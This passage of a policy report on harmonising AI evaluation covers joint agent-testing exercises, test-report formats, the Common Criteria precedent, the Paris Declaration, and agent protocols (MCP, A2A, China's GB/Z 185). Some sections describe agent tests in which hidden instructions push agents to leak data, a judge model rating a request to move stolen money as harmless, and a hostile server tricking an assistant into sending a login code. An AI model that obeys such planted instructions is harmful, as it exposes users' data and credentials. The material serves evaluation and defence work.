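| Pass rate, Model A (larger, closed) | 33–57% | 46% |
| Pass rate, Model B (smaller, open) | 14–35% | 23% |
| Judge model C disagrees with people | 15–36% | 23% |
| Judge model D disagrees with people | 23–41% | 28% |

The two agents' average pass rates differ by 23 points, about the same as the share of tasks on which a judge model and people disagreed. Disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel out, but the judge models were more lenient than people in most languages, while both were stricter in Mandarin. So no single correction would make judge models' scores comparable with human annotators'. In one task, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the judge models classed the request as harmless.

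Annotators also disagreed on whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without anonymising it, and on whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on the pass criteria for such tasks before running the test. The test had only 156 tasks, so the 46% pass rate has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and each result comes from a single run.

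A model can also pass because it is incompetent. On the leak tasks, Model B did 8 points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that it was too weak in Farsi to follow the hidden instructions, and expected models to become less safe in that language as they improve. A foreign regulator that accepted the Farsi score would be relying on a language weakness that the next update might remove.

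The British strand used two sets of puzzles in which an agent searches a computer system for a hidden piece of text. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode has 79 easier ones. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, ten times on each task, then changed one setting at a time. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis.

The choice of puzzles affected the score more than any setting did. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in about two thirds of its attempts at Intercode puzzles but only a tenth of its attempts at Cybench puzzles. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (word fragments), produced almost no extra successes.

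A model's score can change greatly with the number of attempts it gets and how a laboratory counts them. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. If a model solves a task on 30% of attempts, a laboratory that averages all attempts reports 30%. A laboratory that counts the task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds will record it as solved about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97).

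Some failures were the testers' fault. One task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and that mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required downloading a file, but the test machine could not reach the internet, and both models failed every time. A laboratory with a working connection might have reported a higher score for the same model.

Seah and colleagues do not break the hacking results down by team, so the exercise doesn't show how much results differ between laboratories using the same set-up. The 2024 pilot is still the clearest evidence on that question. South Korea and Singapore have also jointly tested agents for data leaks in customer service and office work (Singapore AISI, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*).

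### What a test report must contain

The agent exercise produced two inconsistencies that a stricter report format might have caught. Canada's chapter gives Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1% and France's gives it as 60%, perhaps because one team left out responses that nobody could mark. In the hacking strand, the detailed results show that a higher temperature, a setting for randomness, worsened Model E's results and barely affected Model F's. The closing recommendations swap the two models, as does the published summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

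In 2026, Canada's AI safety institute proposed what test reports should contain at a minimum. Its proposals appear in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of the country's industry ministry (ISED). The table combines these proposals with lessons from the exercises.

| Part of the report | What it should state | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The question the test answers and the kind of user it represents | Applying a test of ordinary use to expert attackers |
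| System tested | Exact version, host, safeguards and tools | Accepting a result for a different version |
| Settings | Prompts, temperature, length limits, number of attempts | Mistaking a difference in set-up for a difference in safety |
| Questions | Origin, date, languages, assumed law, whether public | Counting lawful requests as harmful, or memorised answers as ability |
| Marking | Formula, judge model and its instructions, share checked by people, treatment of unmarkable answers | Comparing lenient marks with strict ones |
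| Faults | Broken tools, missing files, excluded tasks | Reading a technical failure as a safe or incapable model |
| Result | Score, number of questions, confidence interval | Ranking models on a gap that chance could explain |
| Interests | Relationship between the tester and the developer | Treating a company's own test as independent |

In the Canadian post's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better. According to UK AISI's summary, France's institute also advises evaluators to state which decision the test informs and which results would change that decision.

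Some of this information, such as working methods for bypassing safeguards, is dangerous to publish, so the Canadian institute distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can get more under controls, and the developer may need the full details to fix the model. To recognise a result, the foreign regulator has to be one of the trusted bodies. A workable agreement would therefore need the public form, a confidential annex and a secure way to send the annex.

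The Canadian post also warns that too rigid a format could encourage developers to game it. A fixed core with space for extra explanation would reduce that risk. The OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework (HAIP) already works in a similar way. The OECD created it at the G7's request, and organisations use it to report how they apply the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. In version 2.0, launched in May 2026, several questions combine tick-boxes with free text, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each carries it out.

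*Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) describes the framework's seven themes. Organisations explain how they find and assess risks, how they control those risks and secure their systems, what they disclose, and who is responsible when something goes wrong. They also report how they label AI-generated content and trace its origin, what research they fund, and how their work benefits people and the wider world.

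Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026. The reports describe how each organisation works, so a regulator would still need a separate report on each model. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that the links work, but not whether the answers are true. Listing is not certification, though the OECD may remove an organisation that gave false information. Organisations must report at least once a year, which is not often enough to track individual models.

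### A precedent in security-tested products

Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, governments already recognise each other's security tests of IT products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Canada, France, Germany, the UK and the US signed the first version in 1998, and about thirty countries now belong. Some, including the US, Germany, Japan, South Korea and India, issue certificates, while others, such as the UK and Israel, only accept them. China has adopted the underlying standard, ISO/IEC 15408, as a national standard but is not a member, so using the same standard is not enough to get test results recognised.

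A manufacturer lists its product's security functions and the threats they counter. A licensed laboratory tests those claims using a common method. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which the other members accept. Members periodically inspect each other's certification bodies, and a new body has to show its competence on real products before it can issue recognised certificates.

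The certificates use seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, to show how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. At EAL2 the laboratory mainly checks the design and runs tests, while at EAL4 it also examines source code and searches harder for weaknesses. Until 2014, members recognised certificates up to EAL4.

This caused two problems. Manufacturers could choose which functions to have tested, so two EAL4 firewalls might have passed quite different tests. The deeper levels also relied more on each laboratory's judgement, which made results harder to compare and evaluations slower and more expensive. The 2014 revision therefore limited automatic recognition to EAL2, except for products that meet a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed set of requirements and tests for one type of product that experts from several member countries write together. After a transition period,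 an EAL4 certificate without such a profile counted abroad only as EAL2. A group of European countries continued to recognise each other's certificates at higher levels.

The AI equivalent of a protection profile would be a test for one hazard, with fixed settings, marking rules and report form. Countries could automatically recognise the results of such tests and leave open-ended attacks on a model to national laboratories. Using a general label such as "safety-tested, level 4" would repeat the mistake members had to correct in 2014.

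### When the model changes after the test

A Common Criteria certificate applies to one exact version of a product. After a change, the manufacturer writes an analysis of its effects. If the certification body agrees that the change is minor, it extends the certificate without a new evaluation, but a major change requires retesting.

Certifying an exact version and requiring a written analysis of changes can also work for AI, but the distinction between minor and major changes is harder to apply. An engineer can often show that a change to a firewall's menu doesn't alter its encryption code. Further training changes a model's weights, the numbers it uses for every task, so a developer who improves a model's Korean can't show from the weights alone that it still refuses to help with hacking, and has to run the test again.

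Recognition could still save time if countries recognised the laboratory and its method, and each result applied to a specific version of the model. A recognised laboratory would rerun a short automated test after every update, and the full test when the short one showed a change or the developer added tools. If only a content filter changed, the laboratory could repeat the refusal tests and keep its earlier results on the underlying model's abilities. Regulators abroad would receive each new result automatically, without negotiating over it.

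### The Paris Declaration

The newest political commitment to comparable tests dates from 9 November 2026, when French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of governments and AI companies. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), while the Élysée published its version as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

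The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards, tools and methods. The framework focuses on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository. The declaration lists the evaluation network as one way to make methods and results more comparable across regions.

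Sources differ on who signed the declaration. The Dutch ministry lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), a Turkish news report based on a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office, leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, and adds the company Sakana AI and four civil society groups. The declaration is open to new signatories, which may explain part of the difference.

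Neither the United States nor China is on either list. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, and that Google and Meta did not sign. Several American companies have promised to disclose more about their models, but their government has made no commitment under the declaration to publish or use the results. Even the longer list includes only four of the evaluation network's ten members.

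CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticises the declaration for lacking enforcement. The declaration's main gap on recognition is that no government promises to accept another's test results. It also sets no deadline and doesn't define "non-sensitive". The repository could include protocols for attacking models, some of which the Canadian institute would keep from the public. The signatories could start by agreeing on a report form and on which of its fields stay confidential.

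### Recognition before the methods are mature

Waiting has drawbacks. Countries without a testing institute, such as Sierra Leone, must use foreign results or have none. Comparing laboratories' results also improves the test methods. The American, British and Singaporean teams found the fault in the mathematics test only because they compared scores and shared their logs. National testing rules can also become hard to change while countries wait, as they did for chemicals.

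The strongest reason for caution about accepting another country's results is that repeated tests catch mistakes. Suppose each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. If two countries test separately and their errors are independent, both will pass it only 1% of the time. If one accepts the other's result, the chance that both admit the model rises to 10%. If the developer can try three laboratories and submit only the best report, the chance rises to 27%. In practice, laboratories that use the same questions tend to make the same mistakes, so separate tests offer less protection than in this example.

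Countries can prevent this shopping around by requiring laboratories to register each test before running it and to send every result, including failures, to all participating regulators. The 2024 pilot teams had already discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results.

Regulators could start by treating foreign reports as evidence. They would read each report, order only the tests it doesn't cover, and explain in writing why they are repeating any test it does cover. They could later accept a particular test's results automatically, once laboratories had run the test on several new models without conferring and the ratio d had stayed below 1. Automated tests with a single correct answer, such as the mathematics benchmark, are close to meeting this condition. Tests of agents are much further from it, because the people and models that mark them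 still give different marks on about a quarter of the tasks.

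## Aligning the interfaces between models, tools and agents

It is easier to check whether an interface works than whether a model is safe. If two programs use incompatible message formats, one returns an error, whereas a safety assessment requires someone to judge how dangerous a model's answers are.

An interface standard for AI has to specify six things. Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant to book a hotel room in Lisbon for two nights.

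- **Message format:** how the assistant writes the request so that the hotel's software can read it.
- **Description of abilities:** how the hotel states that it can quote prices and take bookings, and which details it needs.
- **Discovery:** how the assistant finds the hotel's software.
- **Identity:** how each side knows who the other is.
- **Permission:** what the traveller has allowed the assistant to do, such as reserve a room but not spend loyalty points.
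- **Errors:** how the hotel reports a failure, so that the assistant doesn't pay twice.

According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*, MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool, and A2A standardises how one agent delegates work to another.

### The booking as an MCP tool call

In MCP, the assistant's software is the client, and the hotel runs a server that offers tools. The client requests a list of these tools. Each entry has a name and an input schema that specifies the tool's arguments and their types. The list also has a time limit, `ttlMs`, so the client can reuse it for, say, an hour before requesting it again.

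The language model picks a tool called `book_room` and fills in the arguments. Under the version that Model Context Protocol (2026) released on 28 July, the client then sends a request like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: book_room
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "book_room",
   "arguments": {"check_in": "2027-03-14", "nights": 2, "guests": 1},
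   "_meta": {"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
     {"name": "trip-planner", "version": "1.0"}}}}
```

A hotel chain's gateway can route or refuse the request by reading only the headers. The body uses JSON-RPC, an older general format for calling a function on another computer. Its `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. The `_meta` field identifies the assistant's software but not the traveller.

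If the hotel wants confirmation, it replies with the result type `input_required` and a question, such as whether the traveller accepts a non-refundable price of €260. The client asks the traveller and resends the original call with the answer in `inputResponses`. Earlier versions needed an open connection for this, but each request now stands alone, so any of the hotel's computers can handle it. To remember a quoted price, the hotel can have one tool return a `quote_id`, which the model passes to the next tool as an ordinary argument.

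MCP uses OAuth, a web standard, to handle permission. The traveller signs in with the hotel chain, which gives the assistant a limited token instead of the password. The July version fixes a vulnerability in this step. An assistant deals with many servers, and a hostile one could trick it into sending a login code to the wrong service. Login services should now include their name in their replies, and clients must check it.

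Error codes need to be specified just as precisely. The release candidate described in Model Context Protocol (2026) replaces MCP's own code for a missing document, −32002, with the general JSON-RPC code −32602. A client that checks only for the old code won't recognise the failure.

### The same booking as an A2A task

With A2A, the assistant gives another agent a goal instead of calling a booking function. It might ask a travel company's agent for "two nights near the conference centre for under €300", and that agent may compare hotels, ask questions and take an hour to finish.

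Rijo (2026) describes such an exchange in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*. The assistant first fetches the remote agent's Agent Card, a file at a fixed address on the company's website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. It can also get the card from a registry, but A2A doesn't define how registries work.

| Object | Main fields | In the hotel booking |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Card | `name`, `provider`, `skills` | The company offers hotel search and booking |
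| | `supportedInterfaces` | The addresses, transports and versions it accepts, in order of preference |
| | `securitySchemes` | How the assistant must prove who it is |
| Message | `role`, `parts` | The request as text, with dates and budget as structured data |
| Task | An identifier, `contextId`, a state | A number for this booking, a number for the whole trip, and the progress so far |
| Artifact | One or more outputs | The booking confirmation |

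The task starts as `SUBMITTED` and becomes `WORKING`. If the travel agent needs the traveller's breakfast choice, it sets the state to `INPUT_REQUIRED` and waits. If it needs further credentials, it uses `AUTH_REQUIRED`. A task that ends as `COMPLETED`, `FAILED`, `CANCELED` or `REJECTED` accepts no more messages, so booking an extra night requires a new task with the same `contextId`.

The assistant sees only what the travel agent returns, so the travel agent may call the hotel's `book_room` tool through MCP without the assistant detecting it. Hiding these calls protects the company's methods, but Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that it also makes mistakes harder to trace and liability harder to assign. If the traveller ends up with a room for the wrong week, the assistant can't tell whether the travel agent or the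 hotel misread the dates.

Neither A2A nor MCP defines what a price is. A schema can require `total` to be a number, but whether that number includes Lisbon's tourist tax depends on what the hotel wrote in the free-text description. Even if two countries adopted identical agent protocols, assistants could still misinterpret whether a hotel's price includes tax. Industries therefore need their own vocabulary in addition to the protocols. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a restaurant's agent that orders ingredients through A2A and reads the stock list through MCP, but uses two more protocols, UCP and AP2, for checkout and payment.

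### Who uses the protocols and who governs them

In July 2026, MCP's main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports a fourfold increase since the start of the year. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same kit again each time they rebuild a program.

More than 150 organisations back A2A, and the cloud platforms of Google, Microsoft and Amazon support it. But according to Rijo, only 5 of 22 AI firms use it.

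The A2A users most relevant to international harmonisation are Chinese companies. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its HarmonyOS operating system, and the agents inside apps. Tencent is also using A2A to connect WeChat to phone makers' assistants, so that users can start messages and calls through them.

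Both protocols began at American companies, MCP at Anthropic in late 2024 and A2A at Google in April 2025. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, which launched it as a project on 23 June (Linux Foundation, 2025). That December the foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) to host MCP and two other projects, Block's goose and OpenAI's AGENTS.md. A2A moved there on 17 August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation's *AAIF Turns One* reports that by its first anniversary AAIF had grown from 49 members to 310 and hosted ten projects. In AAIF's member survey, 89% of respondents were using or evaluating MCP, a high figure, but all of them came from organisations that had joined the foundation hosting MCP.

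AAIF's members are organisations, so it has no national votes, unlike SC 42. The eight top-tier members that the Linux Foundation (2025) named at the launch are all American companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Chinese companies have joined one tier down. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced Huawei and Lenovo among its new Gold members in February, and Ant Group followed in October, when NIST also joined as an associate member (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

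Neutral hosting prevents a single company from changing a protocol at will, but it doesn't give governments a formal say. A government that wants one has to send engineers or rely on its companies.

MCP's maintainers have published five versions in about twenty months. The July version broke existing software but introduced rules to make such breaks rarer. A feature must keep working for at least twelve months after the maintainers mark it for removal. A proposed change to the standard can't become final until somebody has written a matching test for the shared conformance suite, which checks whether a program follows the protocol. Few of the safety standards have a test requirement as good as this one.

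### China's series on connecting agents

China has written its own national series, GB/Z 185-2026, *Artificial Intelligence — Agent Interconnection*, which has seven parts (赵, 2026, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guided the work, a state standards institute organised it, and more than 70 companies took part, according to the ministry's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026). PlusStd's catalogue entry *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026) dates the part on identity codes to 22 May 2026. The market regulator presented the series on 26 June.

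The first part divides the work among five functional domains. In the hotel example, they would look like this:

- The **user domain** is where the traveller's request starts and the booking confirmation arrives.
- The **agent domain** contains the assistant and the hotel's agent.
- The **management service domain** issues identities and credentials and authenticates the agents.
- The **interconnection service domain** keeps descriptions of agents, finds suitable ones and passes messages.
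- The **resource access domain** provides tools, such as the hotel's booking database.

The whole design depends on agent identity. A company registers its agent with an identity registration service, which verifies the agent, opens an account, assigns a unique identity code and issues credentials. The service can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration. Before two agents exchange anything else, each must authenticate the other.

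For now the series is guidance. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (马, 2026) describes it as eight guiding technical documents, which is what "GB/Z" stands for. In December 2025 a first group of 27 organisations, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom, became pilot users of the interconnection protocol. In May 2026 three government bodies called for wider use of key agent standards, including interconnection protocols.

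The identity-code standards are currently voluntary, but at the June press conference an official of the market regulator said it would move them towards mandatory status "at a suitable time" and speed up standards on auditing agents and on transactions between them (付, 2026, *破解“信息孤岛”难题 智能体互联系列7项国家标准发布*). The official gave no date and did not say whether foreign agents that serve Chinese users would need a code.

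The ministry justifies a separate series by arguing that MCP and A2A have not produced a consensus and don't fully meet industry's needs. Huawei's and Tencent's use of A2A weakens the first argument. The second has some merit, at least on identity. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* reports that engineers at the data company Eon put three of their agents behind A2A and found that the protocol didn't carry the identity of the person asking, though they would choose it again.

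### What a gateway could translate

A gateway is a program that translates messages between two systems. The table compares the functions in the ministry's outline of GB/Z 185 with those of MCP and A2A. Engineers would still have to check every field.

| Part of GB/Z 185 | Nearest match | Can a gateway translate it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Overall architecture | Client and server in MCP; client and remote agent in A2A | Partly. The roles match, but neither protocol has a management service domain |
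| 2. Identity codes | None; an A2A agent's web address comes closest | No, this conflicts |
| 3. Registration, accounts, credentials and authentication | OAuth in MCP; `securitySchemes` in A2A | Login methods partly; the choice of issuer conflicts |
| 4. Descriptions of abilities | Agent Card; MCP tool list | Probably, for the content |
| 5. Discovery | The Agent Card's fixed address, or a registry | Partly. A Chinese directory could list foreign agents if it admits agents without codes |
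| 6. Interaction between two agents, in groups, or mixed | A2A messages and tasks | Between two agents, probably; groups only as separate pairs |
| 7. Tool calls | MCP `tools/call` | Probably |

Group conversations are awkward because each A2A exchange has two parties. A discussion of one itinerary among five agents would become ten two-way conversations, which the gateway would have to keep consistent.

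Identity is a harder problem than groups. Anyone who controls a web domain can publish an Agent Card, so an A2A agent is identified by its web address and, optionally, a cryptographic signature on the card. Under GB/Z 185, an agent's identity depends on a registration service agreeing to admit it. Better software won't solve this problem, because a gateway can copy a code between messages but can't make up for a missing registration.

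Suppose an assistant in Shanghai wants to book with a hotel agent in Lisbon that has no Chinese code. A company could register a gateway in China and put 400 foreign hotels behind its single code. The messages would get through, but the code would identify the gateway rather than the agent that took the booking, which breaks the rule of one code per agent. Each hotel could instead register in China, but a Chinese registration service would then have the power to suspend it. China could also accept identities from foreign registries, which requires an agreement between governments, much like the recognition of foreign laboratories.

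The last option is technically feasible. The *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) proposes an identity layer on top of both protocols. It ties a verified identity to the server and tool in an MCP call, and to the Agent Card, task and artifacts in A2A, while each protocol keeps its own rules for everything else. Messages could carry a Chinese identity code in the same way. The two sides can therefore agree on messages before they agree on identity, provided both leave room for a code in the message and the law doesn't make one compulsory for every foreign agent.

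### The cost of bridging

Common protocols save work because they replace a separate adapter for every pair of systems. With 20 assistants and 300 tools, developers would need 20 × 300 = 6,000 adapters to connect everything. If all of them support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), developers need 320 implementations, one for each assistant and tool.

The same problem returns one level up when there are several protocols. With n protocols and one two-way translator for each pair, the number of translators is

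$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Connecting five protocols directly requires ten two-way translators, one for each pair. If each protocol is instead translated to and from a common format, five translators are enough, or four if one of the protocols serves as that format.

| Protocols | Translators, one per pair | Translators with a separate common format |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
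| 6 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |

A common format reduces the number of translators needed only when there are at least four protocols. Fewer protocols compete directly than the number of names suggests, since MCP and A2A do different jobs and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) merged into A2A in August 2025. Connecting China's series with the protocols that originated in the United States mainly requires two translators, one for tool calls and one for exchanges between agents. A new universal format would add another protocol when there are already too many.

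Maintenance strengthens the case for a common format more than construction does. When one of five protocols changes, engineers have to revise four translators if the protocols are connected pairwise, but only one if they share a common format. Such changes are frequent. Version 1.0 of A2A dropped the field that identified an object's type and renamed the state `working` to `TASK_STATE_WORKING`, which broke older software, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*. A sample Agent Card in Ghumare's guide lists each of its three transports twice, once for version 1.0 and once for 0.3. If five protocols each have two versions in use, connecting all ten formats pairwise takes 45 translators instead of 10.

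Although a common format saves work, it requires every message to be translated twice instead of once. Anything the common format lacks is also lost in translation, even when both ends support it. For example, if two protocols allow group conversations but the common format doesn't, agents using those protocols can't hold a group conversation through it.

### What translation loses

Some losses follow from how security works. A digital signature covers a message exactly as the sender wrote it, so once a gateway rewrites the message, the receiver can't verify the original signature. The gateway has to sign the new version, and the receiver has to trust the gateway. Credentials can't be converted either. MCP's July rules tie a client's credentials to the service that issued them and forbid the client from using them with another.

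Some other content can't be expressed in the protocols at all. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, examined the specifications of five protocols for six functions that a group of agents would need to make decisions together. The protocols were MCP, A2A, ACP, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which routes messages between agents, and ERC-8004, a draft for registering agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain. They marked a function "partial" if the specification covered only some of it.

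| Function | MCP | A2A | ACP | ANP | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting and removing members | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| Structured debate | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| Voting | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Recording dissent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Escalation to a human | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
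| Tamper-evident record for replaying a decision | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |

Suppose three agents at a bank check whether a supplier meets its security rules. Two approve, and one objects because the supplier has shown no evidence of encryption. A2A can carry this result as text, but it has no field that marks the objection as a dissent, so the receiving agent may summarise the message as "approved" without breaking the protocol's rules. A translator between A2A and another protocol without such a field can't preserve the distinction between approval and dissent.

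The finding on human escalation depends on how escalation is defined. Xiong and colleagues include escalation to a human among the things that A2A's tasks support, and both protocols let an agent stop and ask a question. Kang and Diponegoro require the protocol to define when a decision must go to a person with authority, for instance when the risk is high. By that test, asking the traveller to confirm €260 is only a request for input. A bank that wants every payment over €10,000 to go to a manager must build this rule itself and can't count on a foreign partner's agent to recognise it.

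It is less clear that these functions belong in an interface standard. Committees have voted by email for decades, although email has no field for votes. Kang and Diponegoro also derived the list of six themselves, and they tested what each protocol can express, not how much a real translator loses. They based MCP's partial mark in part on sessions, which the protocol no longer has. They note that A2A's extension mechanism could accommodate all six functions, but that nobody had yet proposed such an extension.

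Standards committees should require translators to report any information they lose. A gateway could attach a list of the fields it dropped or turned into plain text, and the receiving agent could refuse the task if the list included something it needed, such as a spending limit.

### Work at the formal standards bodies

The formal bodies have so far contributed components and definitions more than complete protocols.

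NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative is still new. NIST has joined AAIF, where engineers already write the protocols, but its associate membership does not commit the US government to adopting them.

Work on agent identity at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is at the stage of individual proposals. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), a draft updated on 26 October, proposes a federated system of registries. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF has not adopted this one. The IETF's older work matters more at present, because A2A's fixed address for Agent Cards and MCP's check on login services both follow published IETF specifications.

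The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) also mainly supplies components for other protocols. MCP uses its Trace Context format to follow one request through several systems. ANP uses its Decentralized Identifiers, which let an agent prove that it controls an identifier without a central registry. A country that wants a registration service to approve every agent is unlikely to accept that design alone.

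MCP is still outside the formal standards bodies, including ITU, but ITU's telephone numbering system is a relevant precedent. ITU assigns country codes and national authorities assign the numbers under them, so a caller in Lisbon can reach Shanghai even though neither Portugal nor China runs the other's registry.

SC 42's most useful contribution so far is vocabulary. ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI agent as, roughly, an automated entity that senses its environment and acts towards goals. This definition is broad enough that it arguably includes a thermostat. A standard on agent identity would need a narrower one, or companies wouldn't know which of their programs to register.

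### Are interfaces the easiest candidate?

The usual argument for aligning interfaces is that everyone gains from connection. This holds for message formats, where even the side that gives up its own protocol does better than if the two sides used incompatible ones, as in the protocol-choice game. Compliance is also easy to check without revealing secrets, since a laboratory anywhere can run the same conformance suite. Four objections may limit how far the argument applies.

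Lock-in exists but is not yet entrenched. MCP's maintainers gave developers ten weeks between the release candidate and the final version to adapt to the protocol's largest revision since launch, and all four main software kits were ready on release day. The industry could still adapt to a negotiated change in the same way. Agent identity is a bigger problem. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) describes the agent identity systems of Amazon, Microsoft and Google as proprietary. It is unresolved whether an agent created on one platform can prove its identity and record on another, so a company could use open protocols throughout and still be unable to move its agents.

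Patents deserve attention before a protocol is adopted, because a specification that anyone may read can still depend on patented methods. When Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation, it said the foundation would provide a framework for managing intellectual property. But contributors can license only their own patents, and a company that never took part could demand royalties after industries have come to depend on the protocol. ISO, IEC and ITU ask participants to declare relevant patents and say whether they will license them. This would be a good reason to take a finished protocol through one of these bodies even if the text did not change.

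A common interface carries hostile instructions as reliably as useful ones. Perfect formatting would not have stopped the hidden commands in the 2025 testing exercise on agents. Xiong and colleagues find that community MCP servers vary in quality and that permission models remain inconsistent. They conclude that it is easy to standardise how a tool presents its abilities, but not easy to standardise decisions about whether to trust it. Governments may also hesitate to connect sensitive systems at all. A standard can reduce the danger by requiring authentication on both sides, as China's series does, and by limiting each token to one task, but the operator still has to decide which tools an agent may use.

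The most serious objection is that the state would control agents' identities. A government could use a registry to stop a fraudulent agent quickly and find out who was responsible for it, but it could also cut off a lawful agent it dislikes. If China made its codes compulsory for foreign agents, other governments might see this as a trade barrier, as they did when China tried to require WAPI, its own wireless security standard. They might also respond with their own compulsory registries, and the hotel in Lisbon would then need a separate registration for every country its guests come from.

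Countries could avoid this by standardising the format of an agent's identity record and letting each state decide how identities are issued. The record would need five fields: the issuer, the identity code, the credential that proves it, an address for checking whether the issuer has suspended it, and the person or company the agent acts for. The last field would close the gap that Eon's engineers found. An American company could name a commercial issuer and a Chinese one a state-approved registration service. Each receiving country would decide which issuers to accept for which purposes, and might accept any issuer for hotel bookings but very few for bank transfers.

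As with translators, ten countries that negotiate this recognition in pairs need 45 agreements. If they instead agree on one set of requirements for issuers, each country needs only to show that its own registries meet them.

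## Choosing where to negotiate a standard and how to give it legal effect

Ten countries that want one set of requirements for agent registries first have to choose where to negotiate it. They could take it to SC 42, form a group of their own or leave companies to write the text. Their choice affects how long the work takes, who has a say in it and whether the finished standard counts in trade law.

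### Why trade law favours open forums

The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade limits how far governments can use product rules to keep out foreign goods. Under Article 2.4, governments must base binding technical rules on "relevant international standards" that exist or are nearly complete, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. Under Article 2.5, if a rule serves a recognised aim and follows an international standard, WTO judges presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless a complaining government proves otherwise.

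These duties can change national law. The EU once reserved the name "sardines" for one species, while an international food standard let exporters sell related fish under names such as "Pacific sardines". Peru complained and won in 2002, and the EU changed its rule.

Suppose a country requires every talking toy with a built-in language model to pass a test that its own laboratory designed. If ISO and IEC had already published a suitable test method, a toy-exporting country could argue that the importing country should have used it. Each government can still choose its own pass mark if the international standard contains only a method, but if the standard also sets a pass mark, a government that wants a stricter one may have to defend it before WTO judges. Governments therefore have a legal reason, as well as political ones, to keep pass marks out of international standards.

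The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade doesn't list the bodies whose standards count as international. A WTO committee instead adopted six principles, which ISO/IEC (2026) repeat in the foreword to their rules of procedure: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. In 2012, the WTO's Appellate Body relied on the openness principle to hold that a standard behind a tuna label was not international, because countries could join the group that wrote it only by invitation. An AI standard from a closed group would face the same objection.

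Governments disagree about which standards bodies qualify under the principles. The United States has long argued that any body that follows them qualifies, including US-based ones such as IEEE. The EU prefers ISO, IEC and ITU, where participation is organised by country.

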